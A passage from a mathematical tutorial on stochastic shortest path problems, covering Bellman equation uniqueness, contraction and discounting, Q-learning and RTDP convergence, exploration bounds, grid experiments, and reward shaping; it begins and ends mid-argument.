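The last term stays bounded, since J has only finitely many values. If this policy were improper, the other term would grow without limit from some state, which is impossible because J(s) is a fixed number. So the policy is proper. As k grows, the probability that the agent has arrived approaches 1, so the last term goes to 0 and J(s) equals the policy's cost.

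The rest of the argument is the same as for graphs. No proper policy has a cost lower than J(s), so if there are two solutions, neither can be lower than the other at any state, and they must be equal.

To prove convergence, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis bound the starting values between two other sets of values. The lower set is J minus a constant at every state except the goal, and repeated backups only raise it. The upper set is what an optimal proper policy would cost if every step had a large extra cost, and repeated backups without that extra cost only lower it. Both sets converge to a solution, and because there is only one solution, everything between them converges to it too.

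### Convergence without contraction

None of this establishes how quickly the values converge. We would have a rate if the backup were a contraction, meaning that each sweep shrinks the distance between any two value functions by at least a fixed factor. The simplest distance is the largest difference at any state, but a shortest-path backup may not shrink it. If two value functions differ by 1 at B, and the agent always moves from A to B, they will differ by 1 at A after the next sweep.

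The remedy is to divide each state's difference by a weight. On the slippery map, use the expected number of steps to the goal under the best policy, which is 3.5 from A, 2.5 from B and 1 from C. Take two value functions whose differences are at most 3.5, 2.5 and 1, so that their weighted distance is at most 1. After one backup with this policy, they differ by at most

- 2.5 at A, which is 2.5/3.5 = 0.71 of its weight;
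- 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.5 at B, which is 0.6 of its weight;
- 0 at C, since its move ends at the goal.

The weighted distance has fallen to at most 0.71. It falls because each move brings the agent one step closer to the goal on average, so the average weight of the possible next states is one less than the weight of the current state.

This works for any single proper policy. It also works for the full backup, with its minimum over actions, if every policy is proper. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* credits this result to A. J. Hoffman, through a proof published by Veinott. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* gives a version that sorts the states into layers. Every action has some chance of reaching a lower layer, and states in lower layers get smaller weights.

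One improper policy can destroy the contraction, even when the theorem holds. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's example has a single state besides the goal, where staying costs 1 and leaving costs 2. One backup turns the value x into

min(1 + x, 2)

Staying forever has infinite total cost, so both assumptions hold and the only solution is 2. But one backup turns the starting values 0 and 0.5 into 1 and 1.5, which are just as far apart, and no choice of weight makes the gap shrink. Value iteration still reaches 2, but the value rises by at most 1 per backup, so it needs 102 backups from −100.

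When value iteration starts from above, a single backup is enough. Bertsekas and Yu show that fast convergence from above is typical. If there is a best proper policy, value iteration from any values at or above that policy's cost shrinks the gap by a fixed factor per sweep, the same factor as for that policy's own backup. A planner that starts high therefore converges at the speed of a contraction even when the full backup isn't one. Discounting makes every backup a contraction whether or not policies reach the goal, which is part of its appeal.

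### Free cycles with random moves

The theorem's second assumption fails when going round in circles costs nothing. Suppose the moves from A to B, from B towards C and from C to A have zero cost on the slippery map, and the three roads to G are unchanged. The improper policy then circulates forever at a cost of 0. Every proper policy must eventually take a road to G, and the cheapest leaves from C, so the best proper cost is 2 from every state. The Bellman equation holds when all three values are 2, but also when they are all 0 or all equal to any other number below 2.

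As before, the starting values decide which solution value iteration finds. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* shows that, when no cost is negative, the best cost over all policies is the smallest nonnegative solution. With finitely many actions at each state, value iteration from 0 finds this solution, while high starting values lead to the best cost among proper policies. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) extends this pattern to a much wider family of problems. When started from high values, the standard algorithms find the best cost among well-behaved policies but may be unable to find the best cost overall.

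It is safer to change the problem so that only one answer is left. Much as on an ordinary map, the repair is to add a small cost, here called δ, but to every step before the goal and not only to the free ones. A policy's total then rises by

δ × expected number of steps to the goal

For a proper policy, this added cost is finite and vanishes as δ shrinks. For an improper policy, it is infinite from some state, as the theorem requires. On the map with free moves, the unique solution becomes 2 + 3.5δ at A, 2 + 2.5δ at B and 2 + δ at C. The multipliers of δ are the expected numbers of steps given earlier. As δ goes to 0, all three values go to 2, the lowest cost of any proper policy.

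A surcharge that is too large can again change which route is best. On the original slippery map, heading for C from B costs 3.75 and takes 2.5 steps on average, while the direct road costs 5 and takes one step. A δ above 0.83 would make the direct road look better. A free cycle is often a sign that the designer has left out a real cost such as time, and adding that cost is better than choosing δ by hand.

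Bertsekas and Yu also use the surcharge to fix policy iteration, which can alternate between a proper and an improper policy when a tie makes both look optimal. In their version, δ shrinks each round, every policy produced is proper, and the costs converge to the best proper cost.

With infinitely many actions, there may be no best proper policy. In another of their examples, the agent picks a number u between 0 and 1, incurs a cost of u, and moves with probability √u to a state where it collects a reward of 1 on its way to the goal. It needs 1/√u attempts on average, so its expected total cost is u/√u − 1 = √u − 1. Among positive values of u, a smaller one is always better, but at u = 0 the agent never leaves and never collects the reward. Adding the surcharge δ to each attempt ensures that a best choice exists here too, since √u + δ/√u is smallest at u = δ.

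### Negative costs

Adding a small positive amount to each step's cost doesn't help when a cycle has a negative cost, because the total may still have no lower bound. If staying in a state costs −0.5 per step, adding 0.1 still leaves −0.4, so the total falls with every step. Bertsekas and Yu therefore require the optimal cost to be finite from every state.

Even then, if moves are random and costs can be positive or negative, the optimal cost itself can fail to satisfy the Bellman equation, which never happens on an ordinary map. In Bertsekas and Yu's example, a free first move leads with equal probability into one of two endless loops. The running total alternates 1, −1, 1, −1 in one loop and −1, 1, −1, 1 in the other. Neither total settles down, so Bertsekas and Yu define the cost as the highest level to which the expected running total keeps returning. That is 1 for each loop. From the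 start, the two totals cancel on average at every step, so the cost is 0, but the Bellman equation would give 1, the average of the two loops' costs.

Adding an exit to the goal from every state, at a cost above 2, gives this problem a proper policy. Looping forever still has a lower cost, however, and the optimal cost still violates the equation. The lowest cost among proper policies does satisfy it, and the surcharge recovers that cost as before.

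## How does a learner find the same values without a map?

Value iteration and Dijkstra's algorithm both start from a complete list of roads and their costs. A learner without that list finds out where a road from B leads and what it costs only by taking it, which means leaving B.

Georgiev and colleagues distinguish the learner's lack of a model from its inability to jump between states. A planner with a model can jump between states in its calculations. Even if a robot has no model, an experimenter might be able to carry it to any state and test every action there. In the hardest case, which is closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns along one unbroken path. It must then be able to reach every state from every other, since a one-way road into a district with no exit would cut it off from the rest of the map. Most experiments make this easier by returning the agent to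 the start whenever it reaches the goal, and each trip from start to goal is called an episode.

### From a backup to a sample

In terms of action values, and with γ = 1, the Bellman equation is

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + E [ min over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Value iteration computes the right-hand side from the old values and stores the result on the left. A learner can't compute the average E because it doesn't know the probabilities. But whenever it takes action a in state s, it observes a cost c and one successor s′, which nature picks with exactly those probabilities. Q-learning uses this one successor in place of the average, and moves the stored value part of the way towards the result:

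Q(s,a) ← (1 − ρ) Q(s,a) + ρ [ c + min over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

The learning rate, ρ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the value moves.

Watkins worked with action values because an agent can learn them from one move at a time. In the equation for J, the minimum is outside the average, so the agent would need the average for every action to compare them, and one move gives it a sample for only one action. In the equation for Q, the minimum is inside the average, so the agent can find it among its stored numbers. It can also choose an action by comparing stored numbers, without knowing where the actions lead.

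On the slippery map, the move from B towards C costs 1 and lands in A one time in five. If the learner already has the right values for C and A, 2 and 5.75, a successful move gives a sample of 1 + 2 = 3, and a slip gives 1 + 5.75 = 6.75. The average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6.75 = 3.75, which is the true action value. But with ρ = 1, the learner stores only its latest sample, 3 or 6.75. With ρ = 0.1, one slip raises the stored value from 3.75 to 4.05, and in the long run the stored value fluctuates around 3.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.34.

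The learning rate has to shrink for the fluctuations to die out, but slowly enough that the learner can still correct a bad starting value. The usual conditions are that the rates for each action add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both. The learner also has to try every action in every state infinitely often. Without discounting, a proof of convergence must also rule out estimates that grow without limit.

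A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the lowest stored value, may break the condition on visits. The direct road from B costs 5. With ρ = 0.5, a single slip raises the value of heading for C from 3.75 to 5.25, so the agent takes the direct road next time. It then never heads for C again, so it never corrects that value. With ρ = 0.1, it takes six slips in a row to make the agent switch. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, discusses this problem using Leslie Kaelbling's term, "sticking". The common remedy is to take an exploratory action, often a random one, on some fraction of moves.

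### Driving until the values are right

If every move has a certain outcome, there is no noise to average out, and the learner can set ρ = 1:

Q(s,a) ← c + min over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

This is an ordinary backup of one state and action. Suppose a greedy learner makes repeated trips from A on the original map, without slips. All its values start at 0, and it breaks ties by taking the road that doesn't lead to G.

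| Trip | Route | Cost | A→G | A→B | B→G | B→C | C→G | C→A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, A, G | 14 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A, B, G | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A, B, C, G | 5 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A, B, C, A, B, C, G | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | A, B, C, G | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| True values | | | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

From the fifth trip on, the learner always takes the best route. Its value for the road from C back to A stays at 4 instead of 6, because 4 is already high enough that the learner never tries that road again.

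Georgiev and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, the update with ρ = 1 reaches the exact action values after finitely many steps. They treat each pair as a state of a larger map, so the update becomes value iteration that backs up one state at a time, in whatever order the agent visits them. Bertsekas showed in 1983 that this form of value iteration finishes in finite time on deterministic shortest-path problems.

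If the values start at 0, they can only rise, and they never exceed the true values, because backing up values that are too low or correct gives a value that is also too low or correct. A round ends once the agent has tried every action at least once more. After k rounds, any stored value that is still too low is at least the cost of some sequence of k moves that doesn't reach the goal. If every cycle has a positive cost, such sequences eventually cost more than the true value as k grows, so no value can stay too low. The proposition's setting allows moves that cost nothing, but cycles made entirely of such moves have to be excluded, because a value on one can stay wrong forever.

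Random moves usually rule out this clean finish, as they did for the planner's sweeps on the slippery map.

### A map without the sweeps

Some agents have a map but not enough computing time to sweep it. Richard Korf's Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), from 1990, plans one move at a time. At each state, the agent adds the cost of each road to the stored value of the place it leads to. It stores the lowest total as the current state's new value and takes the road that gave that total. The value of a state it has never visited is an estimate h(s), as in A*. The agent can't circle forever, because each lap raises the values on the loop until a road out of it has the lowest total. According to *Solving Large POMDPs using Real Time*, if h never exceeds the true cost-to-go, repeated trips eventually lead to optimal behaviour, even with h = 0 everywhere.

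Barto, Bradtke and Singh extended this to random moves in 1995 as real-time dynamic programming (RTDP). For each action, the agent averages over the possible successors. It stores the lowest average, takes the action that gave it, and continues from wherever it lands. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies RTDP as a form of value iteration that concentrates on states the agent is likely to reach. This can avoid a lot of computation, because an optimal policy may reach only a small part of the map from a given start.

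Bonet and Geffner, in *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP*, tested a version of real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) on simulated racetracks. A state was the car's position and velocity, an action changed the velocity, and on one move in ten the car stayed in the same state. On the second of three tracks, RTDP was about ten times faster than value iteration and made about a hundredth as many backups. Their computer couldn't run value iteration over all the states of the largest track. When they restricted it to the 172,216 states that the car could reach, it finished in 207 seconds at their finest precision, which was still no faster than RTDP.

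To get their estimates, Bonet and Geffner first assume that the agent can choose the outcome of each move, which gives values that are never too high. They then do one backup with the actual probabilities. On the slippery map, the first step gives 3 for B and 5 for A, and the backup raises B's value to 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.6, just below the true 3.75.

The original method only converges in the limit, so they also added a rule that stops the search when another backup would change every relevant value by less than a chosen amount ε. Their claim that the values are then within ε of the truth, for small enough ε, is too strong. Suppose an action costs 1 and reaches the goal one time in ten, and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The true value is 10. If the current estimate is 9.9, another backup gives 1 + 0.9 × 9.9 = 9.91, a change of only 0.01, but the error is 0.1. Hansen (2012),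 in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, gives a bound that fits this case. The error is at most the largest change multiplied by the expected number of steps to the goal under either the best policy or the agent's current one, whichever number is larger.

RTDP therefore has the planner's model but updates its values along the agent's path, as a learner does. The entry *Real-Time Dynamic Programming* (2017) in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining says that the method needs an accurate model, and that an adaptive version adds a system-identification component. This component learns the model as the agent acts, whereas Q-learning learns values without building a model.

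### Finding the goal for the first time

Nothing so far limits how long a learner may wander before it first reaches the goal. Steven Whitehead showed in 1991 that this time can grow exponentially with the number of states, even when the outcome of each move is certain. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simple change to the task's representation or to the starting values removes this exponential growth.

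Learning can be slow when the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, and all its values start at 0. Every update before the first arrival replaces 0 with 0. Since all the values are equal, the agent wanders at random, or may loop forever if it breaks ties in a fixed order. Suppose the goal is 20 moves from the start along a line of states. The only move from the start is forward, and from each of the next 19 states the agent can either move forward or return to the start. A random walk reaches the goal only after 19 correct choices in a row, which takes 3 × 2¹⁹ − 2 moves on average, or about 1.6 million.

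Now let each move cost 1 and start the values at 0 again. A greedy agent with ρ = 1 needs at most 609 moves. The reason is visible in the first row of the table above, where the stored values add up to 14, the cost of the trip. When a greedy agent moves from s to s′, it replaces a stored value of J(s) with c + J(s′), where J is the lowest stored value at a state. The sum of all the stored values therefore rises by

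c + J(s′) − J(s)

Over the whole trip, the J terms cancel except for the first and last, which are both 0. (This assumes that every move changes the state.) The cost of the first trip therefore equals the sum of the stored values. These never exceed the true values, so the cost is at most the sum of all the true action values. On the line of 20 moves, that sum is 609.

With n states and unit costs, no action value exceeds n, so if there are at most n² actions, the agent needs at most n³ moves. Koenig proves that this order of growth is tight for Q-learning of this kind. An agent that knows where each possible next move leads, as in LRTA*, stores one value per state instead of one per action, which lowers the bound to order n². Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, report that learning a model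 of the actions, or knowing something about the layout in advance, also reduces the number of moves.

A designer can keep the reward of 1 at the goal and start every value at 1. With a discount factor γ below 1, an action that begins a route of T steps to the goal is worth γ^(T−1), so every stored value corresponds to a number of steps. A value of 1 corresponds to T = 1, as if every untried action led straight to the goal, and a value of 0 corresponds to T = ∞. Koenig shows that an agent whose values start at 1 makes the same moves as one that incurs a cost of 1 per step, and so has the same n³ bound. Starting at T = ∞ is the worst choice for a greedy learner, because every untried action looks as if it will never reach the goal. It was the safe choice for a planner on a map with free cycles, because a planner sweeps every state regardless of its starting value.

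These bounds for Q-learning don't carry over to problems where moves have random outcomes, because bad luck can make an action look worse than it is. Even an agent that knows the best policy may need exponentially many moves. On the line, for example, if each forward move after the first worked only half the time and otherwise sent the agent back to the start, the best policy would need 1.6 million moves on average. Researchers therefore often measure a learner's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy.

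### Tests on small grids

Georgiev and colleagues compared learners with planners on small grids with obstacles, where a robot could move in four directions and every step had the same cost. The planners also started without a map, and explored the whole graph before running Dijkstra's algorithm or value iteration. Q-learning used ρ = 1 and had up to 1,000 episodes of at most 3,000 steps each. A run ended early if all its values matched those of a planner with a perfect model. The averages below are over 100 runs on one grid, Problem 10.

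| Method | Run time (s) | Runs with all values correct | Time until the start's value was correct (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore, then Dijkstra | 0.0025 | 100% | – |
| Q-learning, greedy | 0.33 | 0% | 0.17 |
| Q-learning, 50% exploration | 0.64 | 0% | 0.25 |
| Q-learning, 75% exploration | 1.09 | 76% | 0.35 |
| Q-learning, 90% exploration | 0.62 | 100% | 0.49 |
| Q-learning, 100% exploration | 1.88 | 100% | 1.28 |

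Q-learning found the best route from the start fastest when it chose moves greedily, but it never found all the values that way, for the same reason that the road from C to A kept its wrong value above. Exploring on 90% of moves was the fastest setting that always found all the values.

Exploring first and then running Dijkstra's algorithm was 135 times faster than greedy Q-learning and 250 times faster than the 90% setting. Part of that gap comes from Dijkstra's efficiency, since exploring and then running value iteration was only about 11 times faster than the 90% setting. For a real robot, the number of actions matters more than computing time. Greedy Q-learning took about 23 times as many actions as exploring first, and the 90% setting took about 47 times as many. Q-learning uses each observation for one update and then discards it, so information about the goal spreads back one step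 per visit. A robot that records the graph needs to see each move only once.

The amount of exploration also affected how soon the robot first found the goal. On Problem 0, an open grid, the robot found it after an average of 1,637 actions when moving at random and 2,131 when acting greedily. On Problem 3, it needed 45,428 actions when moving at random and 1,602 when acting greedily. The greedy learners started with equal values everywhere and switched to untried actions as the values of the tried ones worsened, the effect Koenig and Simmons had analysed.

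In a further set of tests, moves had random outcomes. With a set probability, here called the predictability, the robot moved as commanded, and otherwise it did something else at random. One trial of each action no longer reveals the map, so Georgiev and colleagues gave value iteration the true probabilities. Q-learning had to do without them, but got 3,000 episodes. These are the run times in seconds at a predictability of 0.999:

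| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, one state at a time | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Value iteration, full sweeps | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Fastest Q-learning with all values correct in every run | 0.28 | 0.66 |

In the experiments by Georgiev and colleagues, the fastest reliable Q-learning took two to three times as long as value iteration with single-state updates, and less than twice as long as value iteration with full sweeps. Even the slowest setting took only about ten times as long. These figures don't support their claim that dynamic programming converged about two orders of magnitude faster.

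A hundredfold gap does appear at a predictability of 0.99, where Q-learning with purely random exploration ran for 15 seconds on Problem 1 and 31 on Problem 10. No run at this or any other listed setting got all the values right. The start's value was easier to get right. On Problem 10, greedy learners got it right in every run with ρ = 0.5, but in only 1% of runs with ρ = 0.99. Wrong values often lengthened the route only slightly. With ρ = 0.5 and 50% exploration on Problem 1, the start's value was right in only 32% of runs, yet the longest path in any run was 31 steps, against a shortest of 28.

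With random exploration, extra episodes barely changed the average distance from the true values. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the learner had converged to different values, but the fixed learning rate is a simpler explanation. Under noise, a fixed rate keeps every value fluctuating however long the learner trains. The minimum of several fluctuating values is too low on average, which biases the values computed from it.

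Their results with other learning rates fit this. On two smaller grids, a learner that explored at random with a fixed rate of 0.1 passed their convergence test at a predictability of 0.9, but not at 0.7. At 0.7, it passed only with a rate of 1/n^0.7 on the nth visit to each action, which shrinks as the convergence conditions require. At a predictability of 0.5, it passed with that rate on one of the grids, Problem 16, but no rate of decay that they tried was enough on the other, Problem 8.

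## What does a discount factor do to the Bellman equation?

With γ = 1, value iteration finds the right values only if the map's goals and cycles meet certain conditions. With γ below 1, the Bellman equation has exactly one finite solution on any map with finitely many states and finite costs, and value iteration converges to it from any finite starting values. This holds even if the map has no goal or has cycles with zero or negative cost.

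### Why every backup is a contraction

Suppose the largest difference between two value functions, J₁ and J₂, at any state is d. When we back up both at a state s, each action has the same immediate cost in both calculations, and the averages over the next states differ by at most d. The backup multiplies these averages by γ, so each action's two values differ by at most γd.

Taking the minimum over actions can't widen the gap. If a is the best action at s under J₂, then the backup of J₁ at s is at most the value of a under J₁, which is at most γd above the backup of J₂ at s. The same argument works with J₁ and J₂ exchanged, so the largest difference after one sweep is at most γd.

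A sweep leaves any solution unchanged, so the distance d between two finite solutions would satisfy d ≤ γd, which is possible only if d = 0. A solution exists because the changes from one sweep to the next shrink at least as fast as the powers of γ, so the values converge.

This fixes the problem cases from the undiscounted setting. When staying costs 1 and leaving costs 2, the undiscounted backup min(1 + x, 2) maps the starting values 0 and 0.5 to 1 and 1.5, which are still 0.5 apart. With γ = 0.9, the backup becomes min(1 + 0.9x, 2) and maps them to 1 and 1.45, reducing the gap to 0.45. Starting from −100, value iteration reaches the fixed point 2 in 25 backups instead of 102.

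On the map where the road from C to A costs −4, each lap through A, B and C costs −1, so the undiscounted values fall forever. With γ = 0.9, circling forever from A has a discounted cost of (2 + 0.9 − 3.24)/(1 − 0.729) ≈ −1.25, which is the solution of the discounted Bellman equation at A.

However, a unique solution doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches the goal. If staying put is free, moving to the goal costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, the equation J = min(0.9J, 1) has only the solution J = 0, which is the value of staying forever.

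### The price in sweeps

Each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, so cutting it a million-fold takes at most about ln(1,000,000)/ln(1/γ) sweeps.

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Sweeps for a million-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 131 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 1,375 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 13,800 |

For γ close to 1, the number of sweeps is roughly 13.8 times the effective horizon, so an effective horizon ten times as long requires ten times as many sweeps for the same guarantee.

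As on the slippery map, the agent's choices usually become correct before its values do. Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)*, calculated how many sweeps guarantee correct choices. If all the costs are whole numbers and all the probabilities are fractions, the exact values are also fractions, with denominators of limited size. A wrong action is therefore worse than the best action by at least some minimum amount, and once the error in the values is small enough compared with that amount, the planner no longer chooses wrong actions. The required number of sweeps is proportional to 1/(1−γ) and grows slightly faster than the number of states.

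Tseng concedes that this estimate is sometimes too loose to be practical. He also gives a test that lets a planner delete actions as it runs. If the current error is at most Δ, an action whose value exceeds the smallest action value at that state by more than 4γΔ will never become the minimising action in a later sweep.

Tseng's main application is a task that lasts exactly H steps. The ordinary method works backwards through all H steps. Tseng's algorithm stops working backwards once it has found the best policy for the endless version of the task, and uses repeated squaring to apply that policy to all the remaining steps at once. The work grows with log H instead of H. The answer is exact if the endless task has only one best policy.

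### A chance of ending at every step

If costs are counted in full but the task ends with probability 1−γ after each move, at no further cost, the expected total equals the discounted cost. This is because the agent always incurs the first cost, incurs the second with probability γ, and the third with probability γ². The Bellman equation is also the same, because ending contributes (1−γ) × 0 and continuing contributes γ E J(s′). On the original map, γ = 0.9 is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that the trip is cancelled after each road. The driver's expected cost-to-go is then 2 from C, 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 from B and 2 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 4.52 from A, compared with 2, 3 and 5 without cancellations.

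If a task ends with probability 1−γ at each step and has no other way to end, it lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. This average is the formula for the effective horizon, but it isn't a cutoff. With γ = 0.99, the average is 100 steps, but half of all runs end within 69 steps and 37% last longer than 100.

Some tasks end at random, and the ending may have its own cost. *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes* (Andrews and Vladimirsky, 2013) shows how to include it. If a task ends with probability p after each move, and ending in state s′ costs q(s′), the planner adds p × q(s′) to the cost of moving to s′ and sets γ = 1 − p. In one of the paper's examples, moves are free, and ending costs 1 in the agent's current state, 10 in the next state and 0 in the state after that. Crossing to the third state has an expected cost of 10p, compared with 1 for staying, so the agent should move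 only if p is below 0.1.

The random ending also turns every discounted problem into a stochastic shortest path problem whose goal is the end of the task, a reduction Hansen describes as well known. Under any policy, the chance that the task is still running after k steps is at most γᵏ, which approaches zero, so every policy is proper. The discounted contraction is therefore a special case of the weighted contraction for proper policies, where each state's weight was an expected number of steps. Here every state can have the weight 1/(1−γ), and with equal weights the weighted distance shrinks exactly when the largest error does.

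Hansen's error bound carries over in the same way. If another sweep would change no value by more than ε, the current values are within ε/(1−γ) of the true values. The earlier example of an action that reaches the goal one time in ten was already a discounted problem with γ = 0.9, which is why its error was ten times the change the next sweep would make.

### Why the ending has to be random

Bertsekas remarks at the end of *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that a discounted problem can't be treated as a special case of a deterministic, undiscounted problem with a terminal state. For example, if a task has one state and one action, which costs 1 and returns to the same state, its value with γ = 0.9 is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In a deterministic version without discounting, the action must either return, for an infinite total, or end the task, for a total of 1.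 The expected total is 10 only if the action ends the task with probability 0.1 each time it is taken.

A planner could make a separate copy of the state for every time step and assign a cost of 0.9ᵗ to the move from copy t. These moves are deterministic and their costs sum to 10, but there are infinitely many copies and the agent never reaches a terminal state.

Bertsekas connects his remark to a difference in the solutions of the Bellman equation. With certain moves and no discount, as noted earlier, the largest solution he allows is the best cost among goal-reaching policies. He then gives a random example with a larger one. The state is a number x, and each free move leads to x/γ with probability γ and otherwise to the goal. Nothing ever costs anything, so the true value is 0 everywhere. The equation is

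J(x) = γ J(x/γ)

and J(x) = |x| satisfies it as well. This is also the equation of a discounted problem in which the move from x to x/γ is certain. It doesn't contradict the contraction proof, because |x| has no upper limit and its largest difference from 0 is infinite. With infinitely many states, the proof guarantees a single solution only among bounded value functions. Bertsekas himself sees no particular significance in the extra solutions.

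Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't work for all discounted problems, because an optimal discounted path may cycle forever. Andrews and Vladimirsky prove that a similar method works if the agent can always stay put and entering a state never costs less than staying there. Some optimal path then leads to a state where the agent waits for the task to end.

### From total cost back to a discount

The reverse conversion applies when no policy takes more than K steps, on average, to finish from any state. It goes back to Hoffman and Veinott, whose weighted contraction uses the same idea. Feinberg and Huang (2017), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, extend it to infinite state spaces. (MDPs are Markov decision processes.)

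Let μ(s) be the largest expected number of steps to the goal from s under any policy, with μ = 0 at the goal. Since every action uses one step,

μ(s) ≥ 1 + E μ(s′) for every action.

The new problem has the discount factor γ = 1 − 1/K. It divides each cost by μ(s), and replaces the probability p of moving from s to another state s′ by

p × μ(s′) / (γ μ(s))

These new probabilities sum to at most (1 − 1/μ(s))/(1 − 1/K), which is no more than 1 because μ(s) is at most K. Any remaining probability goes to a cost-free terminal state.

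If J solves the original equation, J/μ solves the new one. In the discounted part, γ cancels the γ in the new probabilities, and μ(s′) cancels the μ(s′) that divides the next state's value. What remains for each action is

[ c(s,a) + E J(s′) ] / μ(s)

All the action values at a state have been divided by the same positive number, so the same action is best.

For K = 50, the discount factor is 0.98. On a line of 50 states where each move costs 1 and leads one state closer to the goal, μ(s) and J(s) both equal the number of moves left.

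| Moves left | New cost | Chance of continuing | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With 25 moves left, for example, the new equation gives 0.04 + 0.98 × 0.9796 × 1 = 1. If a state with μ = 50 offered two actions worth 23 and 22, the conversion would change these to 0.46 and 0.44, and the second would still be better.

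Discounting the original costs by 0.98 without the conversion gives the whole line a value of 31.8 instead of 50, and on a map with choices it may change the best route. The conversion avoids this by changing the costs and probabilities together with the discount factor.

The conversion also lets guarantees for discounted problems apply to the original task, which has no discount. With a factor of 0.98, about 684 sweeps cut the weighted error a million-fold. Feinberg and Huang use the conversion to carry over a bound on policy iteration, under which the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of state-action pairs times K log K.

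None of this is possible if some policy never finishes. On the map of A, B and C, the agent can circle from A to B to C and back to A. The condition on μ would require

μ(A) ≥ 1 + μ(B) ≥ 2 + μ(C) ≥ 3 + μ(A)

which no finite number satisfies. K would have to be infinite and the discount factor would be 1. It makes no difference that circling is expensive and no sensible agent would do it, because μ takes every policy into account. Deleting the road from C to A solves the problem. On the slippery map without that road, the slowest policy takes 3.5 steps on average from A, and the factor is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71, the same number as in the weighted contraction.

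### Discounts that depend on the move

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) lets the discount factor depend on the move, written γ(s,a,s′). Setting it to 0 when the agent reaches the goal and to 1 on all other moves gives the ordinary total cost of a trip. If discounting is interpreted as a chance of ending at random, γ(s,a,s′) is the probability that the task continues after that move. With a constant discount factor, the task is equally likely to end on every move, instead of ending only when the agent reaches the goal.

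Setting the discount to 0 on the move that finishes a task removes the need for a special state in which the agent stays forever. In White's example, three states form a row and each move costs 1. Moving right from the third state finishes the task and returns the agent to the first. With a discount of 0 on that move, the values of the states are 3, 2 and 1, and the agent can go on to its next trip.

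Attaching the discount to states instead of moves would give wrong values here. If entering the first state always had a discount of 0, stepping left from the second state would count as finishing, with a total cost of 1. The agent actually still has to cross the whole row, so the total cost is 4.

White tested the difference on a simulated taxi that had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination, with extra costs for turning. The discount was 0.99 on ordinary moves, and White tried three ways of marking the pickup as the end of a subtask:

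- With a discount of 0 on the pickup move, the taxi delivered the passenger at a total cost of 8. It made few turns before the pickup and ignored which way it would be facing afterwards.
- With a discount of 0.1 on that move, some of the later cost still counted, and the total fell to 7.7.
- With a discount of 0 on being at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, the taxi kept driving back to that point and never delivered anyone.

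White proves that the backup for a fixed policy is still a contraction, in a suitably weighted distance, if the policy keeps visiting all the states and sometimes makes a move with a discount below 1. If only arrival at the goal has such a discount, the policy has to reach the goal to meet this condition, so the requirement that the policy be proper applies again.

### Estimates under a discount

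A* changes the cost of each road by h(s′) − h(s), where h is an estimate of the cost-to-go, and this leaves the best route unchanged. With a discount, the added term has to be

γh(s′) − h(s)

Along a trip of T steps from s₀ to the goal G, the discounted sum of these terms is γᵀh(G) − h(s₀). If h is 0 at the goal, the sum is −h(s₀) for every route that reaches it. The sum is also −h(s₀) for a trip that never ends, as long as h is bounded, because γᵀ approaches zero as T grows. Every action value at s changes by −h(s), so the best action stays the same.

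*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced this method to reinforcement learning as reward shaping. The paper uses rewards, so its potential function Φ corresponds to −h. It also proves that, without further knowledge of the task, no other kind of added reward for moves is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose starting values are shifted by the potential. In cost form, starting at 0 with shaping is equivalent to starting at h(s) without it. The two learners also act alike if they choose actions greedily or explore at random a fixed fraction of the time.

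In A*, the perfect estimate was J itself, which reduced the cost of every road on the best route to 0. If h is this undiscounted J but the task has a discount, something is left over. On a shortest path, c = J(s) − J(s′), so the shaped cost of a step is

c + γJ(s′) − J(s) = −(1−γ)J(s′)

The table gives the shaped costs on the original map, where J is 5 at A, 3 at B and 2 at C.

| Road | Original cost | Shaped, γ = 1 | Shaped, γ = 0.9 |
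|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 0 | −0.3 |
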